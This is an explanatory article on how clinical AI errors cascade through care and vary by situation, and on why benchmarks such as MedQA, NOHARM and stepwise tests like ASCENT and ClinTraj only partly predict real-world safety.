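# Cascading failures and situational deviations in clinical AI: what can be measured and what can only be observed in use

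## What are cascading failures and situational deviations in clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning in patient care, for example to estimate a risk, read a scan, draft a note or recommend a treatment. Many of its mistakes do no damage, because somebody notices them or because they concern something unimportant. Two kinds of failure are harder to deal with. In a cascading failure, one error causes or permits further errors at later steps, so that the final harm is much greater than the first error would have caused alone. A situational deviation is unsafe behaviour in a particular combination of patient, place, time and workflow, by a system that behaves acceptably on average. Both are hard to measure, because the harm from a cascade depends on people and records outside the software, and a situational deviation doesn't show up in average performance.

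### Where AI enters care

Risk-score software turns laboratory results, vital signs and diagnoses from the electronic health record into a number, such as the chance that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). When the number passes a threshold, an alert appears on a clinician's screen. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI, which includes these scores, in their record systems, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. The alerts can be frequent. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study in which a widely used sepsis score flagged 18% of hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine.

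AI image readers are used between the scan and the radiologist's report. For example, they mark a suspicious patch on an X-ray or move an urgent scan up the queue. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration's list included more than 1,300 AI devices, of which 1,039 were for imaging, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

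Note-writing tools listen to a consultation, or read the existing record, and draft a note or discharge summary for a clinician to edit and sign. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's authority. Most newer documentation tools run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In a survey reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI in their record systems and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

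Language models also serve as decision support. A doctor types in a case and gets back possible diagnoses, a dose or a plan. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that doctors' use of AI in the United States more than doubled in three years, based on a survey of 1,692 doctors. Agents also act in the record themselves, by placing an order or renewing a prescription. Sometimes a person approves every action, and sometimes only the risky ones. Patients see little of these uses, so they are poorly placed to report problems.

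### Errors, near misses and harm

Most of the terms that patient safety used for mistakes before AI also apply to AI. An error is doing the wrong thing, or failing to do the right thing, in a way that exposes a patient to danger. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines a near miss as an error that did no harm, whether because somebody caught it early or by luck. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), limits the term to events that never reached the patient. Both documents use nearly the same example, a patient who sees that a nurse has brought the wrong pills and refuses them, but PSNet calls this a near miss and IHI calls it a harmless incident. A hospital's count of near misses therefore depends partly on which definition its staff learned. PSNet's wider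 definition suits AI better, since a patient can follow a wrong recommendation and come away unhurt.

Actual harm is an injury that happened, while potential harm is a clinician's rating of what could foreseeably happen if somebody followed a recommendation or left out a needed action. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), an experienced clinician rated each of 178 failures of a medication-checking system on a scale from no harm to death, assuming that the advice was carried out without further review. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), physicians made similar ratings for each decision from admission to discharge. Such ratings can be made even if no patient was injured, but they are not forecasts of harm, because in practice there is usually some further review.

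Actual harm is hard to identify consistently. According to PSNet, even trained reviewers reading the same charts agree only moderately on whether medical care injured the patient.

Cascades are also older than AI. In *A String of Mistakes*, Woolf, Kuzel and colleagues (2004) took 75 anonymous error reports from 18 American family doctors and drew each one as a chain. They called an incident a cascade only if one error led causally to another, and they counted an act as an error only if it was wrong regardless of what came before or after it. By these rules, 58 of the 75 incidents were cascades: 33 had two errors, 17 had three and eight had four. The final error was usually one of treatment or diagnosis (83%). The first was usually one of communication (80%), such as a message that nobody passed on or wrong information in a record. One chain involved a hospital patient on warfarin, a drug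 that slows blood clotting. Nobody had a timely plan for following up an urgent blood count, the nurses did not pass on a low result, and both the diagnosis of internal bleeding and the change of dose came late.

Note-writing AI now works at exactly that early point in the chain, where information moves from one person to the next.

A situational deviation can be dangerous without spreading. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* that a model may perform acceptably across a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule) and still fail in specific clinical contexts. In one of their illustrative cases, the medication history was incomplete, the patient reported daily methotrexate dosing from an outside pill bottle, and the AI relied on the bottle. Mistaking a weekly dose of methotrexate for a daily one can cause severe harm. With a complete history,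 the same system might well have given the right answer.

A situational deviation can arise simply from using a model in a different hospital. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* describes a network that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.931 on images from the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data and 0.815 on images from a third. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the two training sites (34.2% against 1.2%), and ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Much of the network's apparent skill could therefore have come from recognising where the image was taken. A hospital that tested the network only on its own images would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

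### An invented case

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers.

A 78-year-old woman takes an anticoagulant for an irregular heartbeat. She is admitted to hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer, and her doctors stop the drug. At discharge, an AI tool drafts the summary from her record, which still contains an old medication list, and the draft shows the anticoagulant as current. The hospital doctor has nine other summaries waiting and signs it. Two weeks later, her family doctor, who never saw her in hospital, sees the drug on the signed summary and renews the prescription. She takes it and has a second, more serious bleed.

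The first error was one wrong line in a list. Whether the family doctor made an error is debatable, since relying on a colleague's signed summary is ordinary practice. Under the rule Woolf and colleagues used, the chain might contain only two errors, the wrong line and the signature.

To find how often such a chain would run to its end, multiply the chance of each step, given that all the earlier steps have happened:

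P(bleed by this route) = P(wrong entry) × P(signed | wrong entry) × P(renewed | wrong entry, signed) × P(bleed | wrong entry, signed, renewed)

The upright bar reads "given". Here is the sum, starting from 100,000 patients whose doctors stopped an anticoagulant and whose summaries the AI drafted.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The AI summary lists the stopped drug as current | 5% | 5,000 |
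| The hospital doctor signs without correcting it | 40% | 2,000 |
| The next prescriber relies on it and renews the drug | 25% | 500 |
| The patient has a serious bleed as a result | 10% | 50 |

Fifty in 100,000 is 1 in 2,000. The two doctors are barriers, meaning checks that can stop an error before it reaches the patient. They stop 60% and 75% of AI errors, and these shares are called their interception rates.

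The 25% is conditional on the prescriber looking at a signed summary. The same prescriber might let far fewer errors through when looking at an unsigned AI draft. If the barriers tend to fail together, multiplying their separately measured failure rates gives an unreliable result.

The rate of 1 in 2,000 applies only to patients who have had an anticoagulant stopped. If they make up one in 50 discharged patients, the rate across all discharges is 1 in 100,000, and a hospital that looked only at the overall rate could easily miss a serious problem in this small group. The denominator is the number of uses in which the event could have happened, and the same 50 bleeds give very different rates with different denominators.

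Small uncertainties in the four percentages also compound. If each could be half or double its stated value, the answer could lie anywhere between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 125. A wrong entry also stays in the record, so more than one prescriber may see it. If three prescribers consult the summary, each with an independent 25% chance of renewing the drug, the chance that at least one does so is about 58%, and the risk of a bleed rises to about 1 in 865. These figures cover only one way the error could cause one injury. The same line might lead a surgeon to postpone an urgent operation, and a full estimate would have to include all the ways the error could cause harm.

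### Two accounts of where harm arises

The best-known model of such chains comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compares the defences of a hazardous system, such as alarms, people and procedures, to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Every slice has holes, which continually open, close and move. A hole in one slice seldom causes harm, but the hazard gets through when holes in many slices briefly line up.

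The holes have two sources. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as signing a summary without checking it. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and may lie dormant for years. In the invented case, they would include a tool that reads outdated medication lists and a rota that leaves one doctor with ten summaries. In Reason's account, nearly all adverse events involve both. The specific form of an active failure is hard to foresee, but people can find and repair latent conditions before they cause harm. Reason's model therefore predicts that harm arises where weak defences coincide, and it directs investigators to the latent conditions behind unsafe acts.

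The multiplication above roughly expresses this picture in numbers, where each percentage is the chance of meeting a hole. It also inherits a weakness from Reason's model. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes that model as a chain-of-events model and warns that a model's assumptions shape what an analysis finds, so an investigator who expects a chain will probably find one.

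The sociologist Charles Perrow started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and reached a gloomier view. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* names two properties that make a system prone to disaster. Interactive complexity means that two or more failures, even small ones, can combine in ways that no designer or operator anticipated. Tight coupling means that the system has so little slack that nobody can delay a step, change the order or find a substitute, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. Three Mile Island had four failures, including one in a newly installed safety device. Operators could have easily handled any one of the four alone. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because a complex, tightly coupled system cannot escape them, even if they are rare. The entry lists hospitals and medical equipment among the systems to which the theory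 applies.

On this account, harm arises in the connections between parts, and it can arise even when everyone is trying hard to be safe. Adding another check may not help, since the check can itself fail or interact with other parts. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) prefers to divide a system into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the next.

Perrow would class the invented bleed as a component failure, the preventable and far more common kind of accident, rather than a normal accident. Its steps were linear, a careful designer could have foreseen each one, and there were two weeks in which somebody might have noticed the error. But suppose an agent reads the summary and renews the prescription within seconds, while a second program updates the patient's bleeding risk from the same wrong list. Those two weeks are no longer available, and the two programs' outputs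 agree because they share an error. Testing each layer, the approach that follows from Reason's model, should catch most failures, but it will be less effective for those that occur only when the parts run together.

### What can be measured, and where

Some quantities can be measured without putting patients at risk. Reviewers could estimate the 5% in the invented case by comparing AI summaries with the records of patients discharged long ago. Potential harm can also be assessed without risk to patients, and so can a system's response to fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a known error to see whether it spreads and whether anything catches it. The results describe how the system behaved in the test. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) gives a cascade rate for a chain of language-model steps and states that the figure summarises only the experimental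 sequences and does not estimate how often deployed systems fail.

Other quantities can be observed only in live use. The 40% and the 25% depend on how tired doctors treat a document that is usually right, and the 10% depends on who the patients are. Laboratory tests also can't establish how often a stopped anticoagulant turns up on a given ward, or whether the AI's 5% will hold next year, when the patients or the record system have changed (such change over time is called drift). Some of this can be measured in a silent trial, in which the system runs on live patients' data without showing its output to those who treat them. The trial would show how often the wrong line appears but nothing about the signature, because nobody reads or signs the summary.

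People can describe some events but cannot yet give a rate for them. Suppose nobody had thought about stopped drugs. The woman bleeds, and a curious pharmacist traces the prescription back to one line in a summary. Monitoring the model's overall performance would rarely explain a case like this, as Mui and colleagues note, and an ordinary safety report seldom preserves the AI's input, its output or the version in use. Joyce and colleagues add that the report may not mention AI at all. The pharmacist has a detailed account of one injury but no denominator from which to calculate a rate.

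Percentages from collections of such accounts are easy to misread. Woolf and colleagues classed 77% of incidents as cascades, but they studied only reports that 18 doctors chose to file, and they acknowledge that such reports are almost certainly not representative of all errors. Similarly, Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal* that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame those conditions without checking the plants that had both and no accident. The pharmacist's case can still lead to a number, because once someone has described the failure, the hospital can search its records for every patient whose anticoagulant was on hold at discharge and count how many of their summaries list it as current.

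## Why can a system do well on benchmarks and badly in care?

Benchmarks are the easiest way to score a clinical AI system before it reaches patients, and they allow direct comparison between models. The most widely used medical question set, MedQA, has multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A high score is good evidence that a model has absorbed a lot of medical knowledge. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) treats benchmark results as an early signal only, because they reflect recall more than usefulness and often concern a single moment in a patient's care.

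Scores tend to fall as the test tasks come closer to daily work. In *Measuring What Matters*, Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) cite results for leading models that had near-perfect exam scores but scored lower on practical tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.74 to 0.85 on documentation, 0.61 to 0.76 on clinical decision support and 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative tasks. The paper also cites a review of 53 medical benchmarks, of which 94% did not test whether small changes in the input disrupt a model's performance and 92% did not address contamination, the possibility that a model saw the test questions during training.

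Better benchmarks could fix all of this. It is less clear that even an excellent benchmark would predict how a system performs in care.

### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that it would not. Every benchmark rests on assumptions about how people will use the system, and the paper divides these assumptions into two kinds.

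Task assumptions concern the conversation between the user and the model. A benchmark might assume that a doctor writes the question and that one message contains all the facts. Researchers can check these assumptions by collecting real conversations and testing whether the prompts and responses follow the same distribution as those in the benchmark. If they don't, the researchers can build a more realistic benchmark.

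Outcome assumptions concern what happens outside the conversation. Two examples are that the user will act on the model's answer and that the quality being scored correlates with the patient's health. No set of conversations, however realistic, contains this information, so testing these assumptions takes an experiment on human behaviour or a clinical trial.

The invented discharge case involves both kinds of assumption. A task assumption failed if the test records had no outdated medication lists, and an outcome assumption failed if the testers expected the hospital doctor to correct a wrong draft.

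### From 95% to 34%

Raman and colleagues apply the distinction to a trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read medical scenarios, chose the level of care they would seek if this happened to them at home, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. One group of participants could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The other three groups each chatted with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+).

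Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without a model. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a model.

To explain the first of these gaps, Raman and colleagues changed one condition at a time.

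| Who writes, and who answers | Relevant condition named | Drop in points | Assumption dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes one complete prompt and the model answers | 95% | | |
| A patient writes one prompt and the model answers | 83% | 12 | Task: who writes the query |
| A patient exchanges several messages with the model and the model answers | 64% | 19 | Task: one message or several |
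| A real user talks to the model and gives their own answer | 34% | 30 | Outcome: who decides |

More realistic test data could therefore account for 31 of the 61 points. Someone has to observe real users to find the other 30.

In symbols, R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a, where R_B is performance on the benchmark, R_D is performance in use, and Γ_a is the contribution of assumption a. Raman and colleagues call this an approximation, because each contribution depends on the order of the steps. If, to invent a number, a doctor's wording spread over several messages had scored 90%, then making that change first would have lowered the score by only 5 points, and switching to the patients' wording would have lowered it by another 26. Both orders go from 95% to 64%, but which problem looks worse depends on the order. This could happen if vague wording does more damage in a long conversation, where the model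 keeps building on it.

Raman and colleagues point out that the two task assumptions total 31 points in either order, but only if the human decision comes last. If people had first seen the model's answer to a doctor's complete prompt, they might have accepted more of those clearer answers, which would also have changed the split between task and outcome. Raman and colleagues use the numbers only to rank which assumptions to test first, and warn that figures from one trial may not hold elsewhere.

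The models gave users a mix of right and wrong suggestions, so it would also be a mistake to read the last 30 points as patients ignoring good advice. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but they suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. One correct condition was enough for a point, so listing fewer conditions also lowered the score.

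Users also often gave the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message left out something the model needed. In an extreme case, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. An average over many conversations would hide this kind of situational deviation.

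An easy way to make a benchmark more realistic is to have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores. MedQA was no better as a guide. In several cases, models scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions for which users scored below 20%. So even the assumptions about the task probably need data from real users.

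All three models are more than two years old and far behind current ones. A newer model could gain at most five points on the first row of the table, but it might ask better questions and lose much less on the rows below. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on benchmarks but left open whether people using them would also do better. The 34% is therefore a poor guide to how people do with today's chatbots.

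Raman and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers publish a card stating, among other things, who wrote the cases and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. A hospital would compare the card with its own circumstances, test the task assumptions on a sample of real conversations, and only then pay for studies of the most important outcome assumptions. They answer the objection that this costs too much by saying that the task assumptions need only a few samples. A few samples would be enough to notice that patients write vaguely, but far too few to find a rare and dangerous combination of patient and workflow. Raman and colleagues also haven't yet tested whether the cards help.

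### A study in which approval rose and care barely changed

Researchers often score a proxy that is easier to measure than the outcome they care about, and assume that the two are correlated. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several proxies on the same patients.

The study covered 660 visits to two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker, whose training takes three years, saw each patient and drafted a care plan, then revised it after a language model commented on the draft. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. For ethical reasons, nobody treated a patient on the basis of the model's advice. The physicians' ratings come only from visits after the team corrected an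 error in the order in which the plans appeared.

After 95% of visits, the health workers reported that the model had helped them provide better care, and after only 0.5% they reported that it had made an error. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%.

The physicians saw little difference. They found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The share of plans with a missing medication fell by 2.5 points. Tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. Weak evidence suggested that the very worst plans had become rarer, by about one point.

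The research team also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection, so it could check whether the health workers were testing the right people. With the model's help, the health workers added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urinary infection tests, and one of each was positive. They dropped 30 malaria tests on patients who turned out not to have malaria, and one on a patient who did. In that case, the model had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan.

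This is partly because the advice was mixed. The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer to the physician's, so their judgement filtered out little of the unhelpful advice. Poor notes also explain some of the problem, but the model's advice improved only a little when Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's record of the symptoms instead of the health worker's.

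Academic physicians also reviewed the notes for 59 patients whose plans had received especially bad ratings or had changed a lot in quality. They judged that the model's help reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had met these patients put the reduction at 3.6 points, again within the range of chance. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had encouraged more treatment. The academics had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better, but the physicians in the clinic may have had good reason to doubt that more treatment would work for these particular people.

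Raman and colleagues use this study as their example of a failed proxy, which seems right for the health workers' approval. It is harder to say which of the two groups of physicians was closer to the truth. The physicians' ratings are also proxies, because the plans never reached a patient. Finding out whether patients end up healthier requires a trial in which they receive the care, such as one carried out in Kenya.

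### When does evidence settle a decision?

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) states the general problem as a formal condition. Its examples come from fields such as toxicology and materials science, but the condition applies equally to medicine.

Let E(s) be the evidence that a benchmark records about a system s, and let D(s) be the right decision about it, such as adopting or rejecting it. The evidence settles the decision only if systems with the same evidence always call for the same decision, so that some rule φ satisfies D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every system under consideration. Mansouri and Arai call a set of systems with the same evidence a fibre. A fibre is mixed if it contains one system that a hospital should adopt and another that it should reject. Any rule based only on that evidence will get one of them wrong.

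Suppose a hospital is choosing a tool to draft discharge summaries. It will accept one only if fewer than 0.5% of stopped drugs are listed as current on a signed summary. The numbers below are invented.

| Tool | Medication lines correct | Stopped drugs listed as current | Such errors that doctors sign | Stopped drugs on signed summaries | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1% | 40% | 0.4% | Adopt |
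| B | 95% | 30% | 40% | 12% | Reject |
| C | 95% | 1% | 95% | 0.95% | Reject |

A benchmark that records only the share of correct medication lines gives all three tools the same score, so the hospital still can't choose between them. The hospital can separate B from the others by running the tools on old records of patients whose drugs were stopped. This better benchmark addresses a task assumption, but A and C still look identical. They differ only in what doctors do with the drafts (perhaps C writes so fluently that doctors stop checking), and the hospital can discover that only by watching doctors use them.

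Further analysis of the same evidence can't distinguish the three tools, because any ranking, average or confidence interval calculated only from the 95% will be the same for all of them. Mansouri and Arai therefore want benchmark reports to state which decision a score is meant to support, what share of candidates it already settles, and how much more evidence the rest would need, which they call the completion cost.

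Whether the condition holds depends on how finely one reads the evidence. If the three tools had scored 95.1%, 95.2% and 95.3%, no two would share a score, so each would be alone in its fibre. The condition would then hold trivially, but the hospital would be no better able to judge a fourth tool. For continuous scores, Mansouri and Arai group nearby values and check whether other groupings change the result.

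Filling in missing measurements can also require a lot of extra testing. One analysis of a toxicology dataset grouped chemical compounds that had identical results on seven laboratory tests and tried to predict the result of an eighth. In 97.9% of the groups, the compounds differed on the eighth test. Guessing the majority result for each group was wrong for 1.19% of compounds. A more careful procedure, which decided only the clear cases and ran the eighth test on the rest, reduced this to 0.027%, but only 0.66% of compounds were clear cases. If clinical tools behave similarly, a hospital would need the missing measurement for nearly all patients to reduce errors this way.

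### Can a benchmark measure harm directly?

Benchmarks can score harm as well as answers to exam questions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that scores harm, and the paper's current version, from mid-2026, also includes a randomised study of physicians.

The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where primary care doctors send written questions to specialists. Physicians chose 100 of 4,356 such consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered the details so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. The 100 cases and their variants make up the benchmark's 1,100 tasks.

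The team then listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take in these cases. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, rated the potential harm of taking or omitting each action on a scale from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the balance of benefit and harm is unclear. For a simple urinary infection, for example, a standard antibiotic belongs at the high end and an opioid at the low end. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

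A grading program built from language models compares each written plan with the list. It agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, whereas doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37%. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no clear difference among them. Every model did worse on the variants, although the correct advice had not changed. Combining models sometimes helped, provided a strong model did the final review.

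More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This is a concern for patient safety because a doctor reading a draft can notice a dangerous drug, but nothing on the page shows that a test is missing. Some of these omissions may be less serious than they were rated. The grading program often marks an action as omitted if the plan only implies it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add routinely. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as rates of events in real care.

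The randomised study scored each plan on precision (P), the share of its recommendations that were appropriate, and recall (R), the share of appropriate actions that it included. Actions with mild, moderate and severe consequences were weighted 1:8:24. The final score was F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both P and R are high.

In the study, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, such as internet searches and reference works. For two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and for the other two they could use any resource, including AI. Since each physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out. Scores were higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

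The improvement was modest, partly because some physicians didn't use the AI available to them. Those who did sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Even with AI, physicians scored below the leading models working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than what GPT-5.4 scored as they used it. So the physicians and the model missed different things. The comparison between physicians who used the AI and those who didn't is weaker evidence than the rest, because they chose whether to use it.

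This partly answers Raman and colleagues. How people use a model's advice is an outcome assumption, and Wu and colleagues measured it using benchmark cases, without risk to patients. But they needed an experiment with 101 physicians in addition to the benchmark. The physicians also worked only from short written cases, with no ward to run and no patient to talk to.

### Choosing candidates or justifying deployment

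In *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify deploying them. Their main evidence is that many top-scoring models have failed at related tasks in practice, while others with modest scores have brought benefits. They call for more prospective studies, which follow a system as it is used, and for policies that reward developers for doing them.

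An earlier abstract of the position paper made the milder claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness", while the later one states that they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. NOHARM is good evidence against the milder claim, because a hospital can learn quite a lot from a benchmark that finds a potentially severe error in 24.6% of cases for one system and 2.9% for another.

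The stronger claim survives, I think most clearly because of the Nigerian study.

NOHARM's ratings come from experts who read about patients they had never met. The academic reviewers in Kano had also only read about the patients, and they saw an improvement that the physicians in the clinic mostly did not. Wu and colleagues also added missing information to their cases to make the questions answerable, but clinicians' real notes are often less complete.

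The benchmark is also limited by its number of cases, since all 1,100 tasks are versions of the same 100 patients. If a dangerous combination of circumstances occurs in one patient in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that 100 randomly chosen patients will include nobody with it. A benchmark of this size will therefore miss most situational deviations that are this rare, however carefully experts rate the harm. It also scores a single plan written at one moment, whereas stepwise audits follow a patient through a series of decisions.

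Wu and colleagues fairly point out that keeping AI out of care also does harm. Many patients wait a long time for a specialist or never see one. The 37% figure for doing nothing overstates the argument, since the usual alternative to AI is a generalist with ordinary reference works. But in the randomised study, which made that comparison, physicians did better with AI.

Better evidence could also take a long time to arrive. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine published between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

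The disagreement shrinks once deployment is split into smaller decisions. A benchmark is a reasonable basis for dropping a model that does much worse than its rivals on relevant cases, even if this occasionally rules out a tool that would have helped. It is also a reasonable basis for moving a good model into a silent trial, where its mistakes don't affect patients. Letting a system advise doctors requires evidence about those doctors, and letting it act alone requires even more evidence. Some benchmark designers already set roughly these limits. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for lung medicine, recommends starting with silent or simulated use and says its scores don't justify autonomous diagnosis or treatment. *CardioBench* (2026), for heart medicine, also rules out autonomous use and calls for prospective studies of patient outcomes and of how many errors clinicians catch.

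Benchmark scores could eventually stand in for patient outcomes, as laboratory values sometimes do in drug trials. Regulators can accept such a surrogate if earlier trials have shown that it predicts the outcome that matters to patients. Benchmark scores could meet that standard if systems with higher scores repeatedly turned out to be better for patients. Establishing this would take trials of many different systems, with benchmark scores and patient outcomes for each.

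## Can a test reveal unsafe steps behind a correct diagnosis?

A system can name the right disease at discharge after giving dangerous advice along the way. Suppose a patient comes to hospital with chest pain. On the first day the system recommends sending the patient home, and on the second day it sees new blood results and correctly diagnoses a heart attack. It gets full marks for diagnosis, although a patient treated on its advice would have been at home by then. A test that scores only the final answer misses such steps. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested AI judges with planted errors and found that judges shown only the final answer miss them too. To find unsafe steps, researchers have to examine the whole trajectory, which is the sequence of decisions about one patient as information arrives.

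### Scoring the diagnosis at each step

The simplest stepwise tests reveal a case in stages and score the suspected diagnosis at each stage. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes such a test from MedQA exam questions by splitting each question into the sections of a hospital record, such as the patient's account, the physical examination and the laboratory results. For each stage, physicians either wrote which disorders a doctor should suspect and why, or reviewed a language model's draft of this. This produced 3,078 stepwise problems.

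The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.72 on the 305 problems held back for testing. It did worst at the first stage (0.66), when it had the least information. These scores are inflated because at every stage the model received the physicians' correct answers for the earlier stages. When Choi and colleagues gave the model its own earlier answers instead, the score fell to 0.10, and the model did not recover from any of its 275 wrong impressions.

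Part of the drop in score probably comes from some other difference between the two set-ups, although the pattern looks very much like a cascade. The score had already fallen by 0.52 at the first scored stage, where there should be no earlier impression to carry forward.

Other benchmarks test when a model commits to a diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reveals 1,050 cases piece by piece and records whether the model submits a diagnosis before the evidence is sufficient. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatry benchmark, ends each case as soon as the model commits, so a model that commits early never receives the later findings. *ClinEnv* (2026) includes patient-management decisions from real admissions, on which models did much worse, especially at later stages. It compares each decision with what the hospital's doctors did, so it can mark a reasonable alternative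 as a mistake. None of these four benchmarks measures how badly a wrong step could hurt the patient.

### How ClinTraj replays an admission

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues use a procedure called ClinTraj to rate the potential harm of every step. They applied it to 300 cases: 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV (a research database of de-identified records from a US hospital) and 108 cases from ASCENT.

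The researchers split each hospital stay into checkpoints, one at admission and one on each later day with new results, after the results arrived and before the doctors acted on them. When the timing of a result was uncertain, they released it on the latest plausible day, so that any mistake would delay the result rather than reveal it early. They hid the doctors' assessments, plans and discharge orders.

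At each checkpoint, the AI system receives the evidence so far and its own earlier decisions. It lists possible diagnoses and recommends tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. At the last checkpoint, it also gives a final diagnosis. The researchers tested seven systems on the Chinese cases, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two medical models and two teams of AI agents. They tested only the four systems they could host themselves on the other cases, partly because the terms of use for MIMIC-IV prohibit sending its text to public AI services.

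Releasing the evidence in stages makes a big difference to the systems' decisions. In a separate run on the Chinese cases, the systems received the complete record at every checkpoint but had to decide as if it were still the day of that checkpoint. In this run, 51.2% of intermediate decisions openly relied on results that did not exist yet. The share of acceptable final diagnoses hardly changed, but an AI judge found an unacceptable decision in 88.7% of trajectories, compared with 55.3% when the evidence arrived in stages.

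Raters break each decision into parts, such as one test or one treatment, and give every part two scores. Clinical validity (V) runs from 0 for unacceptable to 2 for acceptable. Potential harm (H) runs from 0 for none to 3 for a credible risk of death or permanent injury. An H of 2 means clinically significant harm, such as a complication that needs treatment. The whole decision takes the lowest V and the highest H among its parts, and is considered potentially unsafe if H is at least 2. An omitted action counts only if it was due at that checkpoint or the system explicitly declined it.

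The two scores can differ. An unnecessary blood test may be unjustifiable but nearly harmless. A defensible treatment may carry a real risk, so a step labelled "potentially unsafe" isn't always wrong.

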